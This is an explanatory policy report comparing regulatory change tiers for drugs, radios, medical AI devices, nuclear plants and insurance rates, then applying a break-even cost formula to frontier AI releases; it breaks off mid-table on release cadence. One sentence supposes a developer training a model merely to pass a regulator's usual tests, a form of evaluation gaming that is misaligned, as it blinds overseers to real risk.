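Companies keep changing drugs, radios and reactors for decades after a regulator first approves them. If every change needed as much review as the original product, drug reviewers would spend much of their time on minor changes, such as a new bottle shape. Long-established regulators therefore use change tiers, rules that sort changes to a product already on the market into classes, each with its own procedure.

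Medicine regulators make the fullest use of tiers. For changes to the same product, they may require a company to get approval first, to give notice and wait for any objection, or only to give notice, depending on how much harm the change could do.

### Four tiers for an approved drug

The main US regulation, the eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, sorts manufacturing changes by their potential to harm a drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. It has four tiers:

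- If the potential for harm is substantial, the company needs the FDA's approval before it distributes the changed drug. A new sterilisation method is an example.
- If the potential is moderate, the company files a description and test data, and can start distributing 30 days after the FDA receives them. This covers some new equipment for making protein drugs.
- For certain moderate changes, the company can start as soon as the FDA has the filing. Adding a quality test is one of them.
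- If the potential is minimal, the company makes the change and describes it in its next annual report, as when it replaces a machine with another of the same design.

Under the 30-day tier, unlike an ordinary objection window, a company can begin distribution before the FDA has decided whether the change is acceptable. During the 30 days, the FDA can tell the company that the change needs approval or that information is missing, and in either case the company can't begin distribution. If the company hears nothing, it can start, but the FDA keeps reviewing the filing. If the agency later rejects the change, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug.

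The FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004) requires a company to assess the effects of a manufacturing change before it distributes the product, whatever the tier. Even an annual report must include the results of the company's tests.

A company may also be able to move a type of change to a lower tier, which requires less notice, if the FDA first approves a protocol for it. The protocol reduces the risk by setting out the tests the company will run on those changes and the results that will count as a pass.

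### Moving a factory and rewording a label

Suppose a company wants to move production of a drug to another factory. The regulation doesn't list site moves separately, so the company must apply the general test. For a sterile injection, a move that alters the sterile filling process could let in bacteria, so the company needs approval. If it moves ordinary tablets to a factory that already makes similar ones, the potential for harm is probably moderate, so the 30-day tier would apply. Under FDA guidance, a move also needs approval if the agency has never inspected the new factory for that kind of work. If the company moves only the step that puts finished bottles into cardboard boxes, it can wait to report the change in its annual report.

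The rules for drug labels are much more detailed, and they treat new warnings differently from new claims about what a drug can do. If new evidence links a drug to liver damage, the company can strengthen the warning as soon as the FDA receives its filing. It needs approval before it can claim that the drug treats another disease. It can correct a spelling mistake and mention the correction in its annual report. Most changes to the short summary at the top of the label need approval, even if they add a warning.

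If the FDA receives filings for the tablet move and the liver warning on 4 May, the new warning can go out that day, but the tablets from the new factory have to wait until 3 June. The difference makes sense because an unnecessary warning usually does less harm than a bad batch of tablets, and patients may be hurt while a necessary warning waits for approval.

A company that is free to act at once also takes on more responsibility. The plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) was a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The manufacturer argued that it couldn't be liable for an inadequate warning because the FDA had approved the label. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, partly because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA approval.

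### The European Union's three types

The EU sorts changes to an authorised medicine, which it calls "variations", into three types (MedPath, *European Commission Publishes New Variations Guidelines to Streamline Drug Lifecycle Management*). Type IA covers minor changes with minimal impact, Type IB covers minor changes that require notice beforehand, and Type II covers major changes, such as a new use for the medicine.

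A company can make most Type IA changes and report them later, but must report a few immediately after making them. It must notify the authority of a Type IB change and wait before making it. If the authority doesn't object within 30 days of acknowledging a valid notice, the change legally counts as accepted. This is closer to a pure objection window than the American 30-day tier, where the FDA still has to make a decision after the 30 days. A Type II change needs approval.

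An amended regulation has applied since 1 January 2025, and new guidelines on classification since 15 January 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*. Companies now report Type IA changes in annual updates and can group them, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. If the same change affects several of a company's medicines, the company must use a shared procedure in which one authority assesses the change for all of them. A manufacturer that switches to a new supplier for ten medicines therefore no longer needs ten separate assessments.

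Under the European rules, a change that the guidelines don't list counts as Type IB by default, so the company has to give notice and wait. An American company in the same position decides for itself whether the potential for harm is minimal, moderate or substantial. The European default causes some delay for harmless changes, but it means that regulators learn of unfamiliar changes before those changes reach patients.

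Planning ahead matters more under the new guidelines. Simmons & Simmons' *The Guidelines on the revised Variations Framework are applicable* warns that companies that only react to events will face higher classifications and longer waits.

### Radio equipment and its software

A manufacturer can make three classes of "permissive change" to an FCC-certified radio transmitter without applying for a new certification, according to the eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment*.

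A Class I change doesn't worsen any of the characteristics that the manufacturer reported when it got its certification, and needs no filing. A Class II change worsens at least one of them, but the device still meets the FCC's limits. Class II is a light form of prior approval, because the manufacturer has to file test results and can't sell the modified device until it receives an acknowledgement that the change is acceptable.

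The FCC created Class III for software-defined radios, whose frequency or power can change through a software update. Previously, a manufacturer had to apply for a new approval and wait for it before changing either, according to the Federal Register's *Software Defined Radios* (2001). The FCC proposed the new class in the Federal Register to simplify the filing and spare manufacturers from relabelling a device each time they loaded new software. Manufacturers still have to test the device with the new software and wait for an acknowledgement before loading it.

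Most updates require no filing because they don't affect the router's radio emissions. Suppose a manufacturer updates a software-defined Wi-Fi router three times. The first update fixes the login page and the second adds parental controls, so the manufacturer releases both without notifying anyone. The third lets the router transmit on new frequencies, which requires a Class III filing. The size of an update doesn't matter, so a manufacturer may have to file and wait if it changes one number that controls the power, even though it may be able to rewrite half the code without filing.

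The FCC can sort changes this way because anyone with the right instruments can measure what a radio emits. A manufacturer can test an update before choosing its class, and an official can buy the router in a shop and repeat the test.

A manufacturer can use Class III only if it has made no Class II changes to the device. This stops a company from worsening the hardware and then extending the software limits, which would leave a device quite different from the one the FCC certified.

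### When medical software needs a new submission

The FDA requires many medical device manufacturers to submit a new 510(k) notice for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. For the riskiest devices, which initially needed full approval, the test is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. If a change doesn't meet the test, the manufacturer generally just documents it. Under FDA guidance, a software update made only to improve cybersecurity usually doesn't need a new notice if it has no other effect on the device.

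These rules suit a device that stays much the same for years. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. A program that detects tumours in scans may improve whenever its maker retrains it on new images, but each significant improvement could require another submission, so many manufacturers leave the model as it was.

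In a predetermined change plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new submission. The FDA first suggested the idea for AI in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

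- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also explains how often the changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It must fix the passing results in advance.
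- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers list a small number of specific changes that they can test. For example, one item could be "Retrain the model every quarter on scans from new hospitals, and release it only if it still finds at least 90% of tumours." An item such as "Improve the model as technology advances" would be too vague, because nobody could check whether a later change fitted it.

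If an update fails its test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission, and selling the altered device without one can lead to seizure or a court order. Changing the plan also generally requires a new submission.

The law also limits how far a series of small changes can move other companies' products from what the FDA has reviewed. A competitor that compares its product to a device with a change plan in its own 510(k) notice must use the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as a comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

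### Fibresolve and the few devices that have a plan

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. The first version analysed only chest scans. In version 2, its maker, Imvaria, added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom are Imvaria staff, describe the tests in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). Version 2 had to meet the same minimums as version 1, detecting the disease in significantly more than 30% of patients who had it and ruling it out in significantly more than 80% of those who didn't. The tests also had to show that version 2 was less than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on each measure.

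The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 44.6% of the cases, against 41.0% for version 1, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, against 86.6%. Version 2 detected only three more of the 83 cases, so the difference could be due to chance. The plan required only that the update not be much worse than version 1. The tests showed that it wasn't, so the company could make the update without a new submission.

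Every update Imvaria makes under the plan must meet the same fixed minimums as the original, which guards against the gradual drift that is a known weakness of 510(k) comparisons.

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Public documents for 72% of these plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment, and how the company would tell users.

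Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers haven't been identified yet. One likely barrier is that a company has to know what it will want to change before it sells the product. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses an EU proposal to introduce similar plans, notes that developers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes that early. A company can't plan to add a technique that hasn't been invented, whereas Imvaria could plan to add lung capacity because doctors already used it to assess the disease.

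The FDA reissued its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025, so manufacturers may yet use the plans more. The 5.4% figure also doesn't mean that the other 751 manufacturers' devices needed a plan, since some of those devices may never change enough to require a new submission.

### The screening test at nuclear plants

To get a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the operator of an American nuclear plant has to submit a safety analysis, a report that describes the plant, the accidents that could happen and how its equipment would handle them. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), lets the operator change the plant without approval if the change stays within that analysis and doesn't alter the technical specifications in the licence.

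The operator checks each change against eight criteria and needs a licence amendment if the change meets any of them. Four cover changes that would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or an equipment malfunction. Two cover changes that could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result. Another covers changes that would exceed or alter a limit that protects the barriers holding in radioactive material. The last covers departures from the method of calculation in the safety analysis.

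Suppose a plant has two backup cooling pumps with old electrical controls. Replacing one pump with a similar model from another supplier probably meets none of the criteria, so the operator can go ahead without an amendment. But if the operator replaces the controls on both pumps with the same software, a single bug could stop both at once, and the operator needs an amendment if the safety analysis never considered that failure. The new controls might well be more reliable in normal use, but the NRC has not yet examined this way of failing.

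The operator must write down why the change didn't need an amendment. It keeps the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. It also sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, so the NRC may first read about a change almost two years after the operator made it.

The NRC wants to let operators make more changes this way. In June 2026 it accepted an alternative, risk-based test for some newer plants, in a guide published in the Federal Register. On 1 July it proposed letting operators use estimates of how likely serious accidents are to show that an increase in risk is minimal, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Operators could also adopt some new calculation methods without approval if the NRC had already approved their programme for checking such methods.

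The last proposal resembles a change plan because the regulator would review the process once instead of reviewing every result. Its main appeal is that an operator would no longer need an amendment just because it had switched to better software. But the calculation determines whether a change looks safe, so an error in the checking programme could affect many decisions. The NRC's chairman was aiming for a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027. A separate rule about test data, which gHale (2026) covered in late October in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, was the first major change to reactor regulations under the president's order to speed up licensing.

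### How the tiers compare

| | No notice before the change | Notify-only | Objection window | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | Minimal potential for harm; annual report | Certain moderate changes and stronger warnings | Other moderate changes, 30 days | Substantial potential for harm |
| EU medicines | Most Type IA changes; annual update | None | Type IB, 30 days | Type II |
| US radio equipment | Class I, and software that doesn't affect emissions | None | None | Classes II and III; new certification for larger changes |
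| US medical devices | Changes that aren't significant, and those in an authorised plan | None | None | Significant changes outside a plan |
| US nuclear plants | Changes that meet none of the eight criteria; report within 24 months | None | None | Licence amendment |

Only the American drug rules use all three procedures for changes. The radio, device and nuclear rules have no tier between no advance notice and prior approval, so the choice of tier matters more. A drug company that wrongly calls a major change moderate still has to file it, which gives the FDA 30 days to notice the mistake. If a nuclear operator makes a similar mistake, the NRC gets no filing until after the change is made.

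### When the company picks the wrong tier

In all these systems, the company usually classifies its own change first. It knows the product best, and a regulator that did the classifying would have to look at every change, which the tiers are meant to avoid. But the company also has a reason to pick the quicker tier. The FDA normally aims to decide within four months on manufacturing changes that need approval, so classifying a change as moderate instead can save about three months.

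Olympus, the leading maker of duodenoscopes, made a serious mistake of this kind. Duodenoscopes are flexible tubes that doctors pass down a patient's throat to treat blocked bile ducts, and hospitals clean and reuse them. Olympus redesigned its scope to seal a channel near the tip, concluded that the change didn't need a new 510(k) notice, and began selling the new model in the United States in 2010.

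The FDA disagreed, but didn't ask for a notice until the scope had been on sale for several years. Olympus filed one in 2014. Meanwhile, antibiotic-resistant bacteria were surviving cleaning and spreading between patients. In February 2015, a hospital at the University of California, Los Angeles, disclosed that seven patients had infections linked to the scopes and that two of them had died. The FDA left the model on the market during its review because it feared a shortage, and cleared a modified version in January 2016.

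A review in 2010 might not have prevented the infections, because other manufacturers' scopes also spread bacteria. But it would have given the FDA a chance to demand better cleaning tests before hospitals bought the new model. By 2014, so many hospitals depended on the model that the agency was reluctant to withdraw it.

The San Onofre nuclear plant in California is a more disputed example. Between 2009 and 2011, its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the plant's four steam generators, in which thousands of thin tubes carry hot radioactive water. The operator obtained amendments for some related changes, but decided under section 50.59 that the new design as a whole didn't need one. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear on many others. Steam had flowed past the tubes faster than the manufacturer's computer model predicted, which made them vibrate.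 The plant never restarted, and the operator announced its permanent closure in June 2013.

The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency had missed an opportunity to find weaknesses in the operator's evaluation during a 2009 inspection. But experts disagreed about whether the replacement had needed an amendment, and reviewers who relied on the manufacturer's calculations might have made the same mistake. The case is evidence that inspections can miss a doubtful classification, but it is weaker evidence that prior approval would have saved the plant.

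### Checks on the company's choice

Written records are the most basic check. A nuclear operator has to explain why it didn't seek an amendment, and a device manufacturer that decides against a new 510(k) notice normally keeps a memo with its reasons. Someone at the company therefore has to make an argument that an inspector can read later, and the company will find it harder to claim after an accident that nobody had considered the question. Records work less well if the company writes them to justify a decision it has already made.

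Inspectors use these records to look for changes that should have been in a higher tier. They can read only a sample, and they may overlook a problem in a file they do read, as happened at San Onofre. Radio regulators have an advantage because they can test the product without relying on the company's reasoning. In 2016, the router maker TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 because some of its routers had a setting that let users exceed the certified power limits.

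Penalties give companies a reason to classify changes honestly only if regulators enforce them. In 2018, an Olympus subsidiary pleaded guilty to federal charges of failing to file required reports about infections and other problems, and agreed to pay $85 million. The charges did not cover its decision to sell the scope without a new clearance. A company looking only at this case might conclude that failing to report harm is much riskier than choosing the wrong tier.

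The strongest check is the regulator's right to move a change up a tier before it takes effect. The FDA can do this during the 30-day wait by telling the company that the change needs approval. European authorities can treat a Type IB change as Type II if it may have a significant impact on the medicine's quality, safety or effectiveness. The regulator can act before any patient receives the changed product, and doesn't have to prove that the company acted in bad faith.

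This right is useful only if the company gives notice in time, so it doesn't help with changes in the lowest tier. For these, regulators can publish detailed lists that leave companies less room for judgment, as the EU does, and answer companies' questions before they make a change. The EMA tells companies to contact it or their national authority when in doubt, and the FDA encourages device manufacturers to discuss changes that may not fit their plans. Asking may delay a change by a few weeks, but it reduces the risk that a company guesses wrong and has to take the product off the market.

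## Comparing the costs of the three procedures

Sorting changes into tiers lets regulators match the procedure to the harm a change could do. Waiting also has drawbacks, and regulators can use a short formula to weigh them against that harm.

### A break-even formula

Take the choice between a notify-only rule and an objection window. It depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the change is harmful.
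- L is the loss, in dollars, if a harmful change goes out.
- s is the chance that a review catches a harmful change before release.
- w is the number of days that the firm has to wait.
- B is the benefit lost for each day of waiting.

Under the notify-only rule, the expected loss is p × L. If one change in 100 is harmful and each harmful change costs $1,000, the average change costs $10. A review stops the share s of the harmful changes, so the window avoids an expected loss of p × s × L. But every change has to wait, including the harmless ones, so the window costs w × B. It beats the notify-only rule when:

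p × s × L > w × B

The two cases below are illustrations with invented figures. In one, a company releases a new frontier model, and in the other it edits a system prompt.

| | New model | Prompt edit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Loss if harmful (L) | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Chance that review catches it (s) | 50% | 50% |
| Wait (w) | 30 days | 1 day |
| Benefit lost per day (B) | $1 million | $100,000 |
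| Expected loss avoided (p × s × L) | $50 million | $5,000 |
| Cost of waiting (w × B) | $30 million | $100,000 |

The window is worth having for the new model but not for the prompt edit, and the result for the prompt edit is much more reliable. An edit would have to be 20 times as likely to cause harm to justify a one-day wait, and at the assumed risk the wait should last no more than 72 minutes. For the new model, the window is no longer worth having if p is 0.5% instead of 1%, and nobody can estimate p that precisely.

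B is easy to overstate, because a firm's lost revenue isn't always a loss to society. FinTech Global's *Insurers losing $72.8m every day to filing delays* (2026) reports an estimate by ZestyAI, which sells technology to insurers, that each day of delay in approving higher home insurance rates costs insurers about $12 million. The estimate applies an average increase of 8.49% to $51.7 billion in yearly premiums. Most of that money stays with the customers, who keep paying the old rate. Similarly, if a developer's customers use its previous model or a rival's while they wait, the public loses much less than the developer does. But if the new model would help users far more than they pay for it, the developer's revenue understates B.

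### Adding prior approval

Prior approval usually means a longer wait, which can be written w′, and a higher chance of catching harm, s′. The regulator may also refuse a harmless product. Let r be the chance of that mistake and V the value lost each time. Approval then beats an objection window when:

p × (s′ − s) × L > (w′ − w) × B + (1 − p) × r × V

The left side is the extra harm that approval prevents. The right side is the cost of the extra days plus the cost of wrongful refusals.

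In the same example, suppose approval takes 90 days and catches 70% of harmful models, and the regulator wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones, at a cost of $300 million each. Approval prevents $20 million more in expected losses than the window does, but the 60 extra days cost $60 million and wrongful refusals cost about $6 million, so the window is clearly better. If a harmful model would cost $40 billion instead of $10 billion, approval prevents $80 million more than the window does and is the better choice.

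Nearly all the extra cost comes from the longer wait. If the regulator could decide in 30 days, approval would be cheaper even with the original $10 billion loss. Supporters of approval therefore have good reason to want short deadlines and enough reviewers. But w′ has to include the time companies spend on the extra tests that approval requires.

### What the formula leaves out

The comparison so far assumes that nobody can limit the damage after release. If the regulator can order a suspension and reads the file just as carefully under a notify-only rule, the window prevents only the harm that would occur before a suspension takes effect. If f is that share of the loss, the window saves p × s × f × L.

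For published weights, f is close to 100%, and the window in the illustration still saves $50 million. For a model on the company's own servers, f might be 10%, and the window would save only $5 million. The window costs $30 million, so it breaks even when f is 60%. Keeping a model on a server doesn't guarantee a low f, because a criminal who gets usable instructions for a weapon in the first week still has them after the company switches the model off.

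The formula also treats s as fixed, though it falls when filings pile up. Suppose adding prompt edits to the queue leaves reviewers so busy that they catch 40% of harmful new models instead of 50%. Expected losses from each new model then rise by $10 million. If reviewing an edit saves $5,000, the regulator would have to review 2,000 edits to offset the increase from one new model. A waiting period for small changes can therefore make the public less safe, even without counting the cost of delay.

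Firms also learn what regulators will approve. According to *44% of US rate filings draw a regulator objection, report finds* (Recamara, 2026), insurance regulators mostly raise the same questions in filing after filing. An insurer that learns to answer them in advance saves everyone time. An AI developer that expects certain questions might respond by fixing real faults, which lowers p, or by merely training its model to do well on the regulator's usual tests, which lowers s and leaves p unchanged.

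Multiplying p by L gives a 1% chance of losing $10 billion the same weight as a 0.01% chance of losing $1 trillion. A country could recover far more easily from the smaller loss, so a government may reasonably accept a longer wait to avoid the larger one.

### When liability is enough

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes already has a reason to be careful. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better:

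- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm
- whether the victims would actually sue
- how much each system costs to run

If a developer worth $2 billion releases the model in the illustration, the expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. The developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. If victims have just an even chance of winning a lawsuit, that falls to $10 million. Liability alone would therefore lead the developer to spend far too little on safety. The developer could, however, pay in full for the $10 million loss from a bad prompt edit.

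Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why neither liability nor regulation is enough alone. Regulators set the wrong requirements because they know too little about the risks, and under liability alone companies take too little care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better, which is a good argument against giving an AI developer immunity from lawsuits just because it completed a filing or passed a review.

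### Judging before or after the fact

A regulator often learns a product's real effects only after release. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2011), in *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?*, study this problem with a small model of a merger. The authority can either block the merger at the start, or allow it, watch what happens and undo it later at a cost.

Suppose a merger would last five years, with a 40% chance of bringing the public $10 million a year and a 60% chance of costing it $10 million a year. After the first year, everyone would know whether the merger was beneficial or harmful. On average, the public would lose $2 million a year, so an authority with only one chance to decide should block the merger.

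Suppose a merger has a 40% chance of being good. A good merger brings in $50 million over five years, while a bad one costs $10 million in the first year, after which the authority can undo it. If undoing it costs $5 million, allowing the merger gains $11 million on average, so the authority should let it go ahead. If undoing it costs $30 million, allowing the merger loses $4 million on average, so the authority should block it at the start.

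*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) proves a more general version. If the firm would go ahead anyway, the regulator should block an activity beforehand only if it expects the activity to do net harm and undoing it later would cost more than a certain threshold. This threshold is higher when the activity will last longer or its effects are more uncertain, because the regulator then gains more by waiting to learn what the effects are.

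The effects of frontier AI are very uncertain, and releasing a model is very hard to reverse once its weights are public. Uncertainty alone is a reason to release a model and watch it closely, though people in this debate often use it to argue against release. The argument for blocking a model before release has to rest mainly on harm that nobody can undo.

The new model in the illustration brings $365 million in benefits over a year against $100 million in expected harm, so a regulator that knew nothing else about it should allow its release. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's analysis, the regulator learns only from what happens after release. An objection window is a cheaper way to learn, because a reviewer may find the fault in the file. If nobody reads the file, s is zero and the window only adds costs.

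They also find that the power to undo an activity affects how firms behave:

- It can discourage worthwhile projects. A firm that fears a costly reversal may not start, so a regulator sometimes does better by promising not to look again.
- It can improve a firm's conduct. Facebook's limits on forwarding messages in WhatsApp, for example, could be an attempt to win goodwill with policymakers.
- It can lead firms to make reversal harder. Facebook began integrating WhatsApp with its other services, which made a break-up more expensive.

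An AI developer could do much the same as Facebook by quickly getting hospitals and banks to depend on its model. The regulator would then hesitate to suspend the model, as the FDA hesitated over the Olympus scope.

Regulators could also let firms choose when to be reviewed. Tropeano (2020), in *Ex ante or Ex post?*, finds that giving merging firms this choice always produces a better expected result for consumers than requiring review before the merger. This rule would be risky for AI models because a developer that chose a late review might already have published the weights.

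### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) add a testing stage before release and examine how governments should combine approval, withdrawal orders and liability. The best combination depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company.

If companies bear little of the harm their products cause, they pursue doubtful products for too long, because they still collect most of the gains. The government should then use liability to discourage them. If a good product benefits the public far more than the company, the company has too little reason to develop it. Henry and colleagues would then drop liability and make the approval and withdrawal standards lenient. They cite Covid-19 vaccines, for which several governments protected manufacturers from lawsuits.

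Aircraft fall in between, with fairly lenient certification and a serious threat of lawsuits. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests, far less time than a new drug needs. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The crashes are a strong reason not to rely on liability to make up for a light review.

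AI developers could use this theory to ask for both quick approval and legal immunity, arguing that their models will bring enormous public benefits. But the theory assumes that withdrawing a product stops the harm, so it gives little support for treating published weights leniently.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxing developers for the expected harm doesn't produce the best result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes. They propose that the regulator instead choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use what it learns to release the model or withdraw it. A trial can reveal faults that don't appear in any documents the regulator reviews, though most of the public has to wait while it runs.

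### Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals

Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* examines why regulators approve bad products and refuse or delay good ones. In the model, the company knows more about its product than the regulator does, and decides whether to test it further, submit it or abandon it. The regulator can deter companies from submitting the worst products but struggles to identify those just below its standard, a difference that a single figure for s does not capture.

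A regulator's mistakes also depend on the size of the company. If tests are expensive for a small firm, it has a reason to skip them, so the regulator will distrust an application from such a firm with few test results and refuse some good products. When a small firm has paid for a long series of tests, the regulator infers that the firm believes in its product and may approve it too readily. The pattern is reversed for large firms. Carpenter and Ting found consistent support for their predictions about wrongful approvals in 25 years of FDA decisions on new drugs.

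Both kinds of error can be deadly, but the best-known estimates are shaky. An FDA scientist's memo linked the painkiller Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004, to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. The memo was controversial from the start. Critics of the FDA cite an estimate that delaying one beta-blocker, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting point out that this estimate lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no study confirming it.

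### What US states use for insurance rates

American states use different procedures to regulate similar insurance policies, so the procedures can be compared. The comparison is more useful for measuring the losses from waiting than the benefits of catching harm, because an insurer can refund an excessive premium.

Tennyson (2007), in *Efficiency Consequences of Rate Regulation in Insurance Markets*, describes the main alternatives to prior approval by a state's insurance commissioner. Under file-and-use, the insurer files a new rate and can then charge it without approval, often after a set waiting period. Under use-and-file, it can charge the new rate at once. Some states use "flex rating", a form of change tiers in which rate changes within a set percentage need only a filing and larger ones need approval.

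The labels used in insurance regulation don't always match the definitions used here. The NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), a chart from the association of state insurance regulators, lists Arkansas as file-and-use with 20 days' notice in competitive markets. In other markets, Arkansas has prior approval with a "60-day deemer", meaning the rate counts as approved if the commissioner doesn't act within 60 days. Both procedures are objection windows under the definitions used here, so studies that classify such a state as "prior approval" are partly comparing a long window with a short one.

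### Did prior approval lower prices?

Consumer groups and the insurance industry reach opposite conclusions about prior approval. The Consumer Federation of America (2008) found that car insurance prices had risen faster in states with weaker regulation, while states with prior approval had similar competition and slightly lower insurer profits. Its later report, *What Works* (2013), called prior approval the most effective system for keeping rates low and noted that California was the only state where average spending had fallen since 1989.

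An industry representative replied in Insurance Journal's *Consumer Federation Says Prior Approval Works, Industry Says Not True* (2008) that California still had the second-highest premiums in the country, while Illinois, which left rates to competition, ranked 28th. The federation compared premium increases and the industry compared premium levels, so both could be right. Neither comparison shows what premiums would have been under another system.

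*Deregulating Auto Insurance* (2001), Brookings testimony to Congress that summarises a set of state studies, attributes much of California's success to falling claims. The state enforced seat belt and drink-driving laws more strictly, and a type of lawsuit against insurers ended in 1988.

Studies that compare premiums with claims are more informative. According to Tennyson, they show that regulation reduces insurers' markups and profits on average, with large differences between states. But Leadbetter, Voll and Wieder (2008) review American research in *The Effects of Rate Regulation on the Volatility of Auto Insurance Prices* and conclude that the effect is temporary and that strict regulation doesn't lower prices in the long run.

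Where regulators did hold prices down, some customers had trouble finding an insurer. In Massachusetts, which set rates especially tightly, 72% of drivers were in the state's market of last resort in 1989. South Carolina had an average of 59 car insurers before it deregulated, compared with almost 200 in other southeastern states, and South Carolina's number roughly doubled afterwards. *Rate Regulation and the Industrial Organization of Automobile Insurance* (Suponcic and Tennyson, 1995) also found that stricter states had fewer insurers, particularly low-cost and national ones.

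### Longer waits and larger jumps

Insurers are waiting longer for decisions on their rates. The Insurance Research Council's *Rate Regulation in Homeowners Insurance* (2025) reports that the average wait for home insurance rose from 44 days in 2010 to 63 in 2024. In California, it was 321 days in 2024, twice as long as in 2018. The council's *Rate Regulation in Personal Auto Insurance* reports that the average wait for car insurance rose from 39 days in 2010 to 54 in 2023. The number of car insurance filings stayed at about 10,200 a year, so more filings can't explain the longer wait. Insurers fund the council, but waiting times are fairly easy to check.

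The wait depends heavily on whether the regulator has questions. Recamara reports that 44% of the more than 20,000 filings that states approved in the year to May 2026 drew at least one formal objection. That rate is far higher than for mergers, partly because an objection here is often only a letter asking for more information. Car insurance filings took 9 days without an objection and 52 with one. FinTech Global adds that many objections concern missing documents or unclear explanations, so better filings could remove some of the delay without a change in the law.

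Slow approval can also make prices less stable. Leadbetter and colleagues compared Ontario, which adopted prior approval for car insurance in 1989, with five Canadian provinces that used file-and-use. They estimated how much of each province's price changes came from claims and other costs, then tested whether regulation explained the rest. Prices in Ontario moved more than costs could explain.

One reason is that insurers put off small increases until a larger one justifies the work of filing. By a rough estimate from an informal survey, the approval process also adds about six months to the time an insurer needs to respond to new costs. The evidence is limited because only Ontario had prior approval, and it changed its insurance rules several times in those years. All three researchers also worked for insurance industry bodies.

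More recent research also finds slow adjustment. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Too Rigid to React?* (2025) found that when costs jump, premiums adjust more slowly in Canadian provinces with stricter approval. *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* (Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2022) found that home insurers in strict U.S. states change their rates less often, and by less, after losses. They compensate by adjusting rates in states with looser rules.

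If car insurers do the same, strict regulation elsewhere may have caused some of the price increases that the Consumer Federation of America blamed on weak regulation.

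## New frontier models and updates to them

There are far fewer frontier models than insurance filings, but each model may do things reviewers haven't seen before, and developers often replace them within weeks.

A developer can release a model from a new training run, release a successor made by training an existing model further, or update a model without changing its name. Names don't reliably show which of these has happened. According to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026), Google replaced one model with another inside the same Gemini app in November 2026. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, follows the EU's rule that a developer's later training belongs to the same model.

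### Four models in seven weeks

In July 2026 Google planned to release new models and updates almost every month, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. By autumn it was releasing a model about every 12 days. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon had reached selected users on 28 October.

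The table shows when people would have got access to both models if Google had filed them on those dates. The last column assumes Google kept the same pace.

| Window | Carbon available | Neon available | Google models waiting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 October | 18 November | None |
| 14 days | 11 November | 2 December | About 1 |
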